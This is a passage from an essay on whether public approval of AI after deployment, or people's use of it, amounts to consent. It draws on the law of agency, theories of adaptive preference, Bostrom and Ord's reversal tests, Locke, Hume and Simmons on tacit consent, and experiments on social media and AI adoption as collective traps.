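| Breaking the boy's legs | Glad, but perhaps only making the best of narrowed options | Glad, for good reasons | Leaving his legs alone |
| Declining an implant for a deaf baby | Glad, for good reasons | Glad, for good reasons | Neither |
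| Sending Milo, a bored boy in a children's novel, to school | Wishes he had stayed at home | Wishes he had gone to school | Neither |

The clown's gladness is suspect because it may be an adaptive preference, formed by adjusting his wants to the options he has. Howard thinks the deaf child's gladness need not be suspect, since his mother can reasonably deny that being deaf leaves him with fewer worthwhile lives to choose from. But the child would be glad whichever choice she made, so she has to decide on grounds other than his gladness.

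Stockholm's congestion charge resembles the case of the deaf baby. Most people in Stockholm supported the charge, while most people in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, were content without one. Supporters therefore need to defend the charge on grounds other than public approval, such as shorter queues, though the comparison doesn't count against the charge itself. Such a comparison is harder to make for AI because there is no comparable society without AI to survey.

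Howard's test assumes that the decision-maker has the authority to decide, as parents normally do, and that the person affected can't yet decide for himself, like a baby who might receive implants. These assumptions limit the test more for governments and companies than for families. Most adults can answer a question about a new technology, so anyone who could have asked them and chose not to can't claim the same necessity as a parent or a rescuer.

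### How the law handles it

The law of agency allows approval after the fact, which is called ratification. An agent is someone who, by agreement, acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. Suppose an assistant orders a van in her employer's name without permission. If the employer later ratifies the order, it binds him as though he had authorised it from the start.

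This answers part of Van De Veer's objection. Ratification changes only the future legal consequences of a past act, so it does not need to alter the past. The assistant still exceeded her authority when she placed the order, but by ratifying the order her employer has normally given up his claims against her, much as someone who forgives a debt gives up the claim to the money.

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. In *Ratification*, DeMott, the scholar responsible for drafting the *Restatement*, explains its rules and those of other countries. To ratify, a principal must know all the material facts and approve something specific.

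The Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Martin v. Hickman* (1897) shows why later approval depends on knowledge. Martin sent Clary to offer Hickman $75 for his interest in a house. Hickman said Clary had also promised that Martin would pay off Hickman's $147 debt. Martin took the house and sold it, and learned of the alleged promise about eighteen months later. The court held that Martin had not ratified the promise by taking the house, because by the time he heard of it he could no longer give the house back. People can be in the same position with a technology if they learn the full extent of its drawbacks only once they can't do without it.

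The approval also has to be for the decision in question. DeMott describes a case in which a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects clients from dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court found this unclear, because nothing the client had signed stated that he was ratifying the settlement.

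Several other rules bear on whether living with something amounts to approving it:

- *Silence.* A principal who finds out and says nothing has not necessarily ratified. Courts may infer approval if he knowingly keeps the benefits, but South African courts do so only if no other reading of his conduct is reasonable.
- *Avoiding a loss.* Suppose an agent lends out your money without permission and the borrower goes bankrupt. You can file a claim to get the money back without releasing the agent from liability to you.
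- *Picking and choosing.* Most legal systems won't let a principal ratify only the attractive parts of a deal at the other side's expense.
- *Delay.* Ratification comes too late if circumstances have changed so that it would be unfair to third parties.

The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for the western United States, summarises the standard for ratification as a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. Very few survey answers would meet that standard.

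A more basic obstacle to applying this law to companies is that you can ratify only what someone did as your agent or while claiming to be your agent. Ikuta (2018), in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services*, applied this rule to a marketing firm that had sent unlawful text messages. The recipients argued that three lenders and two other marketing companies had ratified the messages. Ikuta ruled that four of the five could not have, because the firm had never been their agent or claimed to be. The fifth did have such a relationship with the firm, but according to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, it was not liable because it did not know about the violation and had no information that should have prompted it to investigate.

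A company that releases a chatbot is normally acting for itself, not as the public's agent. It may sincerely intend to benefit everyone, but an agent is also under the control of whoever it acts for. The agency model fits elected officials better, since they claim to act on the public's behalf. Even then, it doesn't settle whether a decision was justified, because the law of agency decides who is bound by a contract and who has to pay for a wrong. A court could enforce a ratified deal even if making it was a mistake.

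### From one person to a public

The discussion so far concerns a single person who can say yes or no, but a public is made up of many people who may disagree. *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, a paper on the ethics of defending groups from attack, notes that a group can't consent or refuse in any straightforward sense, as an individual can. If some members want to be rescued and others don't, their answers can't be combined into the equivalent of one person's answer.

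Carter ran into this problem at the end of her article, where she wrote that if a majority wants something like a public medical insurance scheme, the government can introduce it without paternalism because it is not forcing them to do anything they don't want to do. That is true only of the majority, since the people who voted against the scheme must pay for it anyway. Van De Veer found the remark curious given the rest of her theory. The scheme may well be justified, but not by the consent of the people who voted against it.

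In Chwang's terms, a person who doesn't mind a decision afterwards gives up only her own claim to compensation. Even if every other voter in San Francisco came to favour robotaxis, they could not forgive Cruise on behalf of the pedestrian its car dragged along the street.

A majority can decide for a whole group if the group has a procedure for it, as companies do. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* explains that shareholders can clear a director of what would otherwise be a breach of duty if they have had full disclosure and their assent is knowing and uncoerced. A shareholder who is outvoted has at least bought into a company with rules about who votes and how many votes are enough. An opinion poll has no such rules, and the people who answer it have not agreed that their answers will decide anything.

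Stockholm's referendum on its congestion charge was much closer to ratification than a poll would have been. Voters had tried the charge, so they knew what they were judging, and the question was specific. But the vote came after the trial and before the permanent charge, so only the trial had to rely on approval after the fact. Voters gave ordinary advance permission for everything that followed.

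A later poll of residents misses people who have died or moved away. Van De Veer's worry about lightning is minor when a death has nothing to do with the decision, but more serious when the decision itself killed people or drove them away, because they have the most reason to object. Suppose a dam floods part of a valley where 1,000 people live, and 400 of them have to leave. Ten years later, 450 of the 600 who stayed say they approve of the dam. A pollster would correctly report 75% approval among residents, but those 450 people are only 45% of the original population. Similarly, a survey of San Francisco voters would miss a taxi driver who lost his living to robotaxis and moved away.

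Later approval can also come from people who weren't born when the decision was made. The *Restatement* says that a principal can ratify an act only if it existed when the agent acted, which is why a company can't ratify a contract that its promoters signed before it was set up. A generation that grows up with a technology may be entirely happy with it, and may know it better than anyone who argued about it at the start. But these people never opposed the decision, so their approval isn't a change of mind, and they can't withdraw the objections of the people who did oppose it.

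## Should approval after deployment outweigh opposition before it?

Approval after deployment and opposition before it are both evidence about whether a technology makes people's lives better. When the two conflict, the obvious reason to trust the later opinion is that it comes from people who have lived with the technology. This reason is stronger the more closely their opinion reflects how the technology has affected them.

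### What experience corrects

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), an article on the ethics of enhancing human intelligence, cites evidence that people systematically overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last. If a driver opposes a new toll because she expects to be furious about it for years, she is objecting partly to anger she probably won't feel.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* measured mistakes of this kind by having participants discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, and comparing the support they expected with the support they felt they received. People found the chatbot much more supportive than they had expected (Cohen's d of 0.91, where 0.8 is conventionally a large effect). Even those who had asked for a human but got the chatbot rated it afterward about as highly as the people who chose AI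 had rated it beforehand. Those who asked for a human and got one felt less supported than they had hoped, though strangers were also less judgmental than people had feared. A poll taken before the conversations would have recorded these mistaken expectations as opinions.

Experience can also show people that they were badly off before. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who apparently felt no anger about their lack of clean water until a government programme raised the subject. They then began to demand clean water and electricity, and they would not choose to return to their old way of life. Nussbaum thinks political principles should give weight to such judgements. John Stuart Mill likewise thought it mattered that people who have tried both liberty and its absence prefer liberty. With most technologies, only people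 old enough to remember life before the technology can make this kind of comparison, and there are fewer of them every year.

### Sour grapes

The same women show why contentment can mislead. Before the programme, a survey might have found them satisfied with conditions that left them malnourished.

This problem is usually called adaptive preference, a term from the political theorist Jon Elster. His *Sour grapes*, first published in 1983, starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks so only because he expects to go without them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him. If satisfying preferences were all that mattered, keeping them from him would do no harm, since he doesn't want them. Approval of a technology likewise can't justify it if people like it only because they see no prospect of being rid of it.

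In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke points out that you can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. Similarly, a company with an unpopular product can improve it or wait for people to adjust. Zinke argues that changing the preference sometimes seems right, so adjustment is not always a trick. But an approval rating alone isn't enough to tell whether the product improved or people adjusted.

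Elster, as Nussbaum summarises him, suggests a way to tell learning from adaptation. Changes of mind that come from learning tend to last, while adaptive preferences reverse when circumstances do. Someone who prefers the city while living in it and the country after moving there is adapting. By this test, Stockholm's voters look more like they had learned. They chose to bring back a congestion charge after seven weeks without it, though seven weeks is not long.

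The emotional-support experiments are harder to classify. Afterwards, 70.1% of the people assigned to the chatbot said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. People had become more inclined to choose whichever kind of partner they had been given. That looks like adaptation, but each group had also learned something good about its own partner and nothing new about the other. Similarly, a public that lives with a technology learns a great deal about it but very little about what might have developed in its place.

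The researchers also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Participants' preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans. The shift was more than a passing effect of one chat, but it happened only when the conversations turned personal.

Elster distrusts adaptive preferences because they form without a person's conscious decision. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, replies that hunger and tiredness arise the same way, and that this doesn't make the desire to eat or rest suspect. Colburn objects instead to covert influence, where the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox in the fable can't admit that he dislikes the grapes because they are out of reach and still believe that they are sour. An office worker who knows she is stuck with a chatbot and deliberately looks for something to like about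 it is doing what philosophers call character planning, which Colburn thinks can support a person's autonomy. Her survey answer, however, would look the same as that of someone whose preference formed like the fox's.

### When does adaptation discredit a preference?

Nussbaum thinks Elster condemns too many adapted preferences. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish, and are probably better off for it. She herself wanted to be the best opera singer in the world and adjusted to the fact that she wouldn't be. She argues that adaptation is a reason to discount a preference when people have stopped wanting a central good that they have a right to, such as health or political equality.

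Her clearest evidence comes from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, a public health institute surveyed an area near Calcutta. It found that 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Allocating medical care by these answers would have favored the widowers.

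Serene Khader shares the concern about harm but doesn't think people with adaptive preferences are irrational or unaware of what they are doing. A review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* quotes her definition of an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that people might be persuaded to change if they examined it and their conditions improved. She also warns outsiders against seeing adaptive preferences too readily. They may mistake a person making the best of a bad situation for someone who likes it, overlook a forced trade-off in which a person gives up one good to protect another, or take an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

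Most approval of AI passes these tests easily. People who have stopped minding chatbots' bland prose have not given up a central good. It would be more worrying if benefit claimants stopped expecting a human to hear their appeals because no office offered human hearings any more. AI companionship is a hard case. People who turn to AI for emotional support often do so because they have nobody else to talk to, and a lonely person who concludes that human company is overrated may be in the fox's position. But Khader's warning applies here too, since another user may have plenty of friends and simply prefer to discuss some things with a machine.

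Nussbaum and Khader both need an account of what a good life requires before they can say which preferences to discount. People disagree about that account, so it is awkward for a government or company to apply their tests to its own critics or supporters. But doing without such an account would mean accepting what the widows said.

### Technologies that change the standard

Opinion can also change because people have begun to judge by different standards. When a technology causes this, philosophers call it technomoral change. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) sort the ways it happens into three domains, including how people make decisions.

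*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, which Ibo van de Poel co-wrote in reply to Danaher and Sætra, examines three historical cases: the contraceptive pill, the early pregnancy test and brain death. It argues that the moral implications of "brain death" and "reproductive autonomy" became clear only through their interplay with new medical technologies. The idea of brain death emerged as ventilators and organ transplants spread. Someone might have objected in advance that surgeons would take organs from patients whose hearts were still beating. Many people would now answer that those patients are already dead. They may be right, but they are relying on a concept that the objector didn't have.

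Swierstra observes in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* that an emerging technology can unsettle the norms people need to discuss whether it is desirable. This makes it harder to treat opinion after deployment as the earlier opinion with more information added. If the pill made people more relaxed about sex outside marriage, and they then approved of the pill partly for that reason, their approval is not independent support for it.

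This doesn't mean the old standard was right. Swierstra argues against moral rigidity and for "moral resilience", the ability to respond well as technology changes the world. Like Howard's woman who is glad of her piano lessons, someone who defends the pill can still give reasons for it, such as the control it gives women over when they have children. Defenders of AI would need such reasons too. If people come to think it polite to let a chatbot write a letter of condolence, we won't be able to tell from approval figures alone whether they have dropped a pointless convention or lost something worth keeping.

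### Opposition beforehand is distorted too

The best reply to these reasons for discounting approval after deployment is that opponents have adapted too, to a world without the technology. Status quo bias makes people more likely to oppose a technology before launch and to approve of it afterwards. Bostrom and Ord cite a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Most of each group preferred the price and reliability they already had, and under 6% wanted what the other group had.

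Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect this bias in judgements about whether a change would have good consequences. It has four steps:

1. Take a proposal to change some quantity, which critics think would do more harm than good.
2. Ask the critics about changing the same quantity in the opposite direction.
3. If they think that would also be harmful, they believe the present amount is better than either a little more or a little less. Bostrom and Ord call such a point a local optimum.
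4. Ask why the present amount should happen to be at such a point, since few amounts are. If the critics have no good reason, suspect status quo bias.

They use intelligence as an example. Most people who think it would be bad to make everyone cleverer also think it would be bad to make everyone less clever. Together, these views imply that people are now about as clever as they should be.

Suppose a hospital's radiologists read 100 scans a day and have a long waiting list. The managers want to deploy an AI program that would raise the total to 140, but critics object that the extra scans would lead doctors to treat harmless abnormalities. To apply the reversal test, we ask a critic whether the hospital would do better to read only 60. If she says yes, because the hospital already scans too many people, she passes, since she isn't attached to the present number. If she says no, she has to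 explain why 100 is the right number.

There may be a good reason to resist a change. Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs of a transition can outweigh its benefits, and mention the United States' reluctance to adopt the metric system. A likely but small gain may also not be worth the risk of a very large loss. But judgements about costs and risks can be biased too, so Bostrom and Ord added a second test.

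Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test begins with poison in the water supply. The poison causes mild brain damage, so people take a permanent gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone smarter than before. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would probably have been good even if there had never been any poison.

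At the hospital, the test would go like this:

1. A staff shortage cuts the radiologists' output from 100 scans a day to 60. Ask whether the hospital should install the program, which would add 40 and restore the total to 100.
2. Some years later the radiologists are back to full strength, so with the program the hospital reads 140. Ask whether it should switch the program off to get back to 100.
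3. Anyone who would install the program and then keep it has a strong reason to think it was worth installing without the shortage. Either way, the hospital ends up with a full staff, the program and 140 scans a day.

The test separates two things people might mean by the status quo. A critic attached to the familiar number of scans should want the program switched off at the second step, while one who dislikes interfering should want it left on. A critic who would leave it on can hardly say that 140 scans are too many.

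### What the reversal tests leave open

The hospital example also shows a weakness in the tests. By the second step, the hospital has already paid for the program and trained its staff, so a critic can reasonably favor keeping the program without conceding that it was worth buying. Bostrom and Ord say the double test already accounts for transition costs, but it can miss them when a technology is expensive to install and cheap to run.

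The tests also deal with amounts, but much of the opposition to AI is about methods. Bostrom and Ord assume that their intelligence enhancement is medically safe. A patient may want the hospital to read 140 scans a day and still worry that the program makes mistakes no doctor will notice. And when a technology is new, the amount in use is zero, so nobody can propose less. Anyone applying the tests then has to pick another quantity to reverse, such as the total number of scans, and the result may depend on that choice.

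Bostrom and Ord concede that the reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. The test is therefore of little help with superintelligence. Clarke (2016) argues that critics can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

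The tests can also count against later approval. Someone who likes Stockholm's congestion charge at its present level, and would oppose raising or lowering it, has to explain why that level is right too.

Even a perfect reversal test would not settle who may decide to make a change. Bostrom and Ord ask only whether the consequences of the change would be good, and leave open whether other moral limits apply to making it. Everyone might agree that 140 scans are better than 100 and still disagree about whether the managers should have asked the patients first.

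### How much does later approval tell us?

Opinions before and after deployment are both distorted, so the weight each deserves depends on how much it is affected by whether the technology is good. In an invented example, 100 of 200 technologies are good for people on the whole and the other 100 are bad, so before we see any polls, each has a 50% chance of being good.

Suppose that after deployment a majority comes to approve of 80% of the good technologies. People also adapt easily, so a majority comes to approve of 60% of the bad ones. That makes 80 good technologies and 60 bad ones with majority approval. If you learn that a technology has won approval, the probability that it is good is

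80 ÷ (80 + 60) = 57%.

The approval has raised the probability by only seven percentage points. If people adapted less, and only 20% of the bad technologies won approval, the probability would be

80 ÷ (80 + 20) = 80%.

| How often bad technologies win approval | Opinion after deployment | Good | Bad | Probability that the technology is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Majority approves | 80 | 60 | 57% |
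| 60% | No majority approves | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 20% | Majority approves | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 20% | No majority approves | 20 | 80 | 20% |

This calculation does not use the size of the majority. Good technologies win approval equally often in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often bad ones win approval.

The same calculation can include earlier opposition. Suppose that, because people are attached to what they have, a majority initially opposes 60 of the 100 good technologies and 80 of the 100 bad ones, and that this opposition doesn't affect the chance of approval later. If people adapt easily, 48 of the opposed good technologies (80% of 60) later win approval, and so do 48 of the opposed bad ones (60% of 80). A technology that went from opposition to approval then has a 50% chance of being good, the same as before either opinion was known. If only 20% of the opposed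 bad ones win approval, the numbers are 48 and 16, and the probability is 75%.

Neither approval after deployment nor opposition before it automatically outweighs the other. Nobody knows how often bad AI technologies win approval, and this is hard to estimate because withdrawn technologies drop out of the record. But approval is stronger evidence in a technology's favor when people can see its faults and get rid of it, because bad technologies are then less likely to win approval.

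### When people still disapprove

When people adapt easily, lasting disapproval is more informative than approval. In the table's first two rows, approval raises the probability from 50% to 57%, while the lack of it lowers the probability to 33%. People who still dislike something after living with it for years do so despite the usual tendency to come to like it. By this reasoning, Americans' worry about AI should carry some weight, because it is as high as it was in 2023 although far more of them now use AI.

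But this worry may have little to do with using AI. Concern jumped before most Americans had tried ChatGPT, and people have since read about rogue agents and heard predictions of mass unemployment. If alarming news kept 60% of good technologies and 80% of bad ones unpopular, lasting disapproval would lower the probability that a technology is good only from 50% to 43%.

Experience can also bias people against machines. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites evidence that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make equivalent mistakes. A chatbot could be as reliable as the clerk it replaced and still lose the public's trust sooner. Deployment may therefore not always bias people towards approval, and the argument from lasting disapproval depends on that bias.

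Fear of losing one's job is a forecast, and people are bad at forecasting how long they will be upset about something. But an accountant who has watched a program do half her work knows something about her prospects that an economist may not. If she uses the program every day, finds it excellent and still wishes nobody had built it, her disapproval comes partly from experience, even though the harm she fears hasn't happened yet.

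## Is using AI a way of agreeing to it?

Using an AI product can mean agreeing to its terms, but it rarely means agreeing that companies should have deployed AI, because hardly anyone who opens a chatbot is giving an opinion on that.

Still, the argument from use is stronger than it may sound. More than a billion people use AI, largely by choice. People usually have to give something up when they make a choice, but not when they tell a pollster they are worried. Someone who complains about chatbots but consults one every evening may not mind them as much as she says.

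For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a random sum from $1 to $500. They estimate that the average user would want $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. Americans' opinion of AI fell in polls over roughly the same period, so anyone who trusts choices over opinions has a reason to discount the polls.

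Individual answers varied widely around the average. Half of users would have given up AI for about $11, while 12% turned down even the highest offer. The offers were also hypothetical, so this evidence for trusting choices over surveys comes from survey answers. Even real payments would show only how much people value having AI, which is closer to approval than to consent.

### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

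The idea that using something amounts to agreeing to it is much older than AI. John Locke argued in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody can be subject to a government without consenting to it. Since few people say they consent, he held that anyone who enjoys any part of a country tacitly consents to its laws, whether by owning land there, lodging for a week or "barely travelling freely on the highway".

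Locke's argument about tacit consent gives defenders of AI less support than they might hope. He thought that tacit consent obliges a person only while he enjoys the benefits, and that becoming a full member of a society takes an express promise. On those terms, someone who uses a chatbot has to follow its rules until he closes his account, but he has promised nothing about AI in general. Locke's highway example is also awkward for them, because a resident who fought a plan for a motorway and lost can drive on it without conceding that the government should have built it, especially if the old road has closed.

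David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), objected that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on small daily wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume argued that saying the peasant consents by staying is like saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by remaining aboard, when he can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

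The ship is a poor comparison for a chatbot that anyone can close, but another of Hume's points applies directly to AI. He thought a person's conduct can express consent only if he believes the matter depends on his choice. Someone who learns to use AI because she has heard it is inevitable believes that it doesn't depend on hers. Hume also described how people obey a new ruler at first from fear and necessity, then gradually come to see him as rightful. In his account, they eventually consent, but only because they think long possession has already given him the right to rule, so their consent can't be the source of that right.

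Hume thought consent was the best foundation for a government, but so rare that lawful governments usually need another. The truest tacit consent he found was that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. A person who reads about a chatbot, compares it with others and subscribes is in much the same position.

### Five conditions and three users

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, asked when silence can count as consent, a question he had first taken up in an article in 1976. In his example, a company chairman announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections and hears none. The board members have consented by saying nothing. Simmons sets five conditions for this:

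1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows it.
2. The person has a reasonable period in which to object and knows how to do so.
3. It is clear when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the person.

A chairman who told objectors to cut off an arm would break the last two conditions. So would one who let members object only by resigning and giving up their company benefits.

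Simmons wrote these conditions for silence, but he thought nearly any act could express consent given the right conventions. The table applies the conditions to three people who use AI.

| Condition | Subscribes to a chatbot | Has orders from an employer to use one | Sees AI summaries in search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that consent is called for | Yes, for the contract | Doubtful, since an order is not a question | No |
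| Has time and a known way to object | Yes, before paying | Only if the employer invites objections | No |
| Knows when it is too late | Yes | Only if the employer sets a date | No |
| Can object easily | Yes | Depends on the employer | Depends on the search engine |
| Can object without extreme cost | Usually | Not if the job is at stake | Yes |

The subscriber has consented to a contract, even if he only wanted help with his essay. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* describes a park with a notice that everyone who enters must obey certain rules. People go in to enjoy themselves, not to take on obligations. Raz, a legal philosopher, thinks it is enough for consent that they believe going in will commit them.

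But when the subscriber signs up, nobody asks him whether the company should have released the chatbot. If the question is whether he consented to its deployment, he fails the first condition like everyone else.

Some workers have much less choice. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that some employers require staff to spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the small chunks of text in which AI companies measure use. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) describes employees who feel this pressure even when AI slows them down, and who lie about how much it has helped. It is unclear how common strict requirements are, and not everyone complies. *Why are so many workers opting out of AI?* (Sandle, 2026) describes Canadian workers who decline to use AI.

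An employee who would lose her job by refusing is in the same position as the board members who can object only by resigning. But Simmons thought silence would still count as consent if a board member was merely nervous about talking to the chairman, or afraid of losing a lift to the station. So if a manager invites objections to a new chatbot and an employee keeps quiet to avoid an awkward conversation, she may well have consented to using it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for work, which includes both enthusiasts and people whose employers require it.

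People who use search engines may not realise there is anything to agree to. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% don't, and 10% aren't sure. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least one adult in ten reads AI summaries without using a chatbot. The summaries are easy to ignore, but being able to object easily isn't enough for consent when nobody has asked people whether they agree. Someone who can't tell whether they have read an AI summary certainly hasn't agreed to it by reading it.

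If a search engine had a prominent off switch for its AI summaries, leaving them on would be closer to a choice. Without one, a person can only scroll past them or change search engines. Other AI is harder to avoid. If a bank replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot, a customer who needs to dispute a payment may have to talk to it, and she will then count as a user.

Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, tries to defend tacit consent by defining it as the absence of active dissent. This is fairer to critics of AI than treating use as consent, since someone who campaigns against AI would not be consenting to it by using it. But it also makes the number of users largely irrelevant, because consent then depends on how many people object. A lack of objections means little if people had no good way to object.

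Heavy users may still owe something for the benefits they have enjoyed. Simmons thinks Locke confused enjoying benefits with consenting, and that any obligations we acquire by enjoying them come from fairness or gratitude. A student who relies on a chatbot for her whole degree and then campaigns to ban it might be a hypocrite, but she has not broken an agreement.

### Social media as a collective trap

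A defender of AI could make the weaker claim that people's use of it shows they *would* have agreed if asked. Simmons accepts that conduct can show this but denies that it amounts to consent. Economists have tested a similar claim about social media.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people who use TikTok and Instagram are glad the platforms exist. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The students knew that the researchers would later draw a sum at random and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would take it, so someone who exaggerated could miss an offer she would have liked.

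The researchers then varied what everyone else would do. The average answers below come from their summary for policymakers, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A user quits alone | Users want $55 | Users want $47 |
| A user quits while the researchers ask the other participants on campus to quit too | Users want $39 | Users want $37 |
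| All participants on campus quit | Users would pay $24 | Users would pay $6 |
| The same, with non-users' answers included | Students would pay $43 | Students would pay $9 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. These answers are consistent because a student who quits alone misses what her friends are doing, and there is much less to miss if they all quit. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. For comparison, the researchers also asked about a maps app, and only 5% of students would have preferred a world without it.

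The results don't mean that most users hate social media. By the money measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred their campus without the platform. When the researchers asked about a world without it, the figures were 33% for TikTok and 57% for Instagram, so the answer depends a good deal on the question. College students may also be more afraid of missing out than older people. Some of the researchers have a stake in the subject because they founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media.

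Even so, many students regularly used a product they would have paid to remove from their campus. Their use was a poor guide to how they would have answered if asked whether to introduce it.

### Is there a similar trap for AI?

The $124.50 for AI and the $55 for TikTok both measure what people want to be paid to quit while everyone else keeps using the product. If the economists had asked only that question about TikTok, they would have concluded that students were glad to have it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out AI's effects on other people. There seems to be no study yet of what users would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone to give up AI together.

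Much of what people do with AI could not trap others into using it. If you ask a chatbot for a soup recipe, your neighbour is no worse off. But people who are competing can be trapped. Suppose 20 people apply for a job and one of them gains an advantage by using a chatbot to improve her application. Once all 20 do the same, the advantage is gone, but none of them can stop without falling behind, even though all 20 might have preferred to write their own.

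Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, found signs of this among parents of teenagers. In their main experiment, 993 American parents said how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. One in every hundred would actually receive either the subscription or money, depending on their answer. Parents were willing to pay over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20% did.

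Yet many of these parents would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI. Among those who had read only about its benefits for writing and language, 44% preferred a ban. Others also read about an experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions scored nearly 20% lower on a later test without it. Of these parents, 57% preferred a ban, but they were willing to pay about as much for the subscription as the first group.

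The researchers asked another group of parents about a ban, telling them to imagine that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI. Support hardly differed between the two cases. If parents had paid more simply because they took other families' use as a sign that AI was good, support for a ban should have been lower when more teenagers used it. When parents who wanted a ban explained why they let their own child use AI, the most common reason was the fear of falling behind, though only about a fifth mentioned it.

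This study is the closest AI counterpart to the TikTok experiment, but it is weaker evidence of a trap. Parents answered yes or no about a ban without having to put a price on it. They also stated what they would pay in all four scenarios on one screen, which may have encouraged them to give different amounts. And most parents who had not read about the risks did not want a ban. The study shows that pressure from other people's use can raise demand for AI, but not that most users would prefer a world without AI.

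A school system can act for every family at once, which no single family can do. *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1*, from IFS, a family-policy institute that advocates on the issue, reports that New York City is banning AI in the classroom up to eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year. In a poll by IFS, 75% of parents supported a pause on AI in schools and 25% opposed it. Those figures add up to 100%, so they don't show undecided parents, who would probably have been numerous.

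### People who do not use AI

In February 2026, 51% of American adults did not use chatbots. If using AI counts as agreeing to it, then not using it should count as refusing, and by that measure a narrow majority refused.

People have many reasons for not using AI, so non-use does not by itself show refusal. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey in Italy, about 40% of the 373 non-users either did not know that chatbots existed or could not use them. The other 60% preferred not to use them or saw no point. Someone who has never heard of chatbots has not refused them, and someone who finds them useless may be happy for others to use them. Some people do refuse on principle. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), researchers who gave ethical reasons for avoiding AI tools most often mentioned environmental impact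 or the way companies train and run AI systems.

Staying away from a technology does not protect people from its effects. In the social media experiment, 83% of the students who did not use TikTok would have paid something for their campus to go without it, a larger share than among users. An illustrator who never uses AI can lose clients to people who use image generators. She may also benefit from AI, perhaps through a medicine that researchers discovered with it, but she did not choose that either. She cannot have agreed to AI by using it, because she does not use it. If its deployment is legitimate with respect to her, the reason must be something other than use, such as authorisation by a legislature.

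## Does democratic legitimacy require consent before deployment?

There are four main views on what must happen before a company may deploy a technology among people who never agreed to it. Suppose a company has built a program that can copy anyone's voice from a few seconds of recording. Some customers will have lost their speech to illness. Others will want to phone a stranger's grandmother, pretend to be her grandson and ask for money.

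| View | What legitimacy requires | The voice program |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | Everyone whom the technology puts at risk agrees first | Anyone whose voice it could copy, or whom a copy could fool, can stop the release |
| Democratic authorisation | A law, or a body that answers to voters, permits the deployment | The legislature allows voice copying and sets limits on it |
| Contestability | Affected people can challenge the decision and have it changed | The company releases the program, but people can complain to a body with the power to withdraw it |
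| No special permission | The product is lawful | The company releases the program, and the courts deal with fraud |

### The public as research subjects

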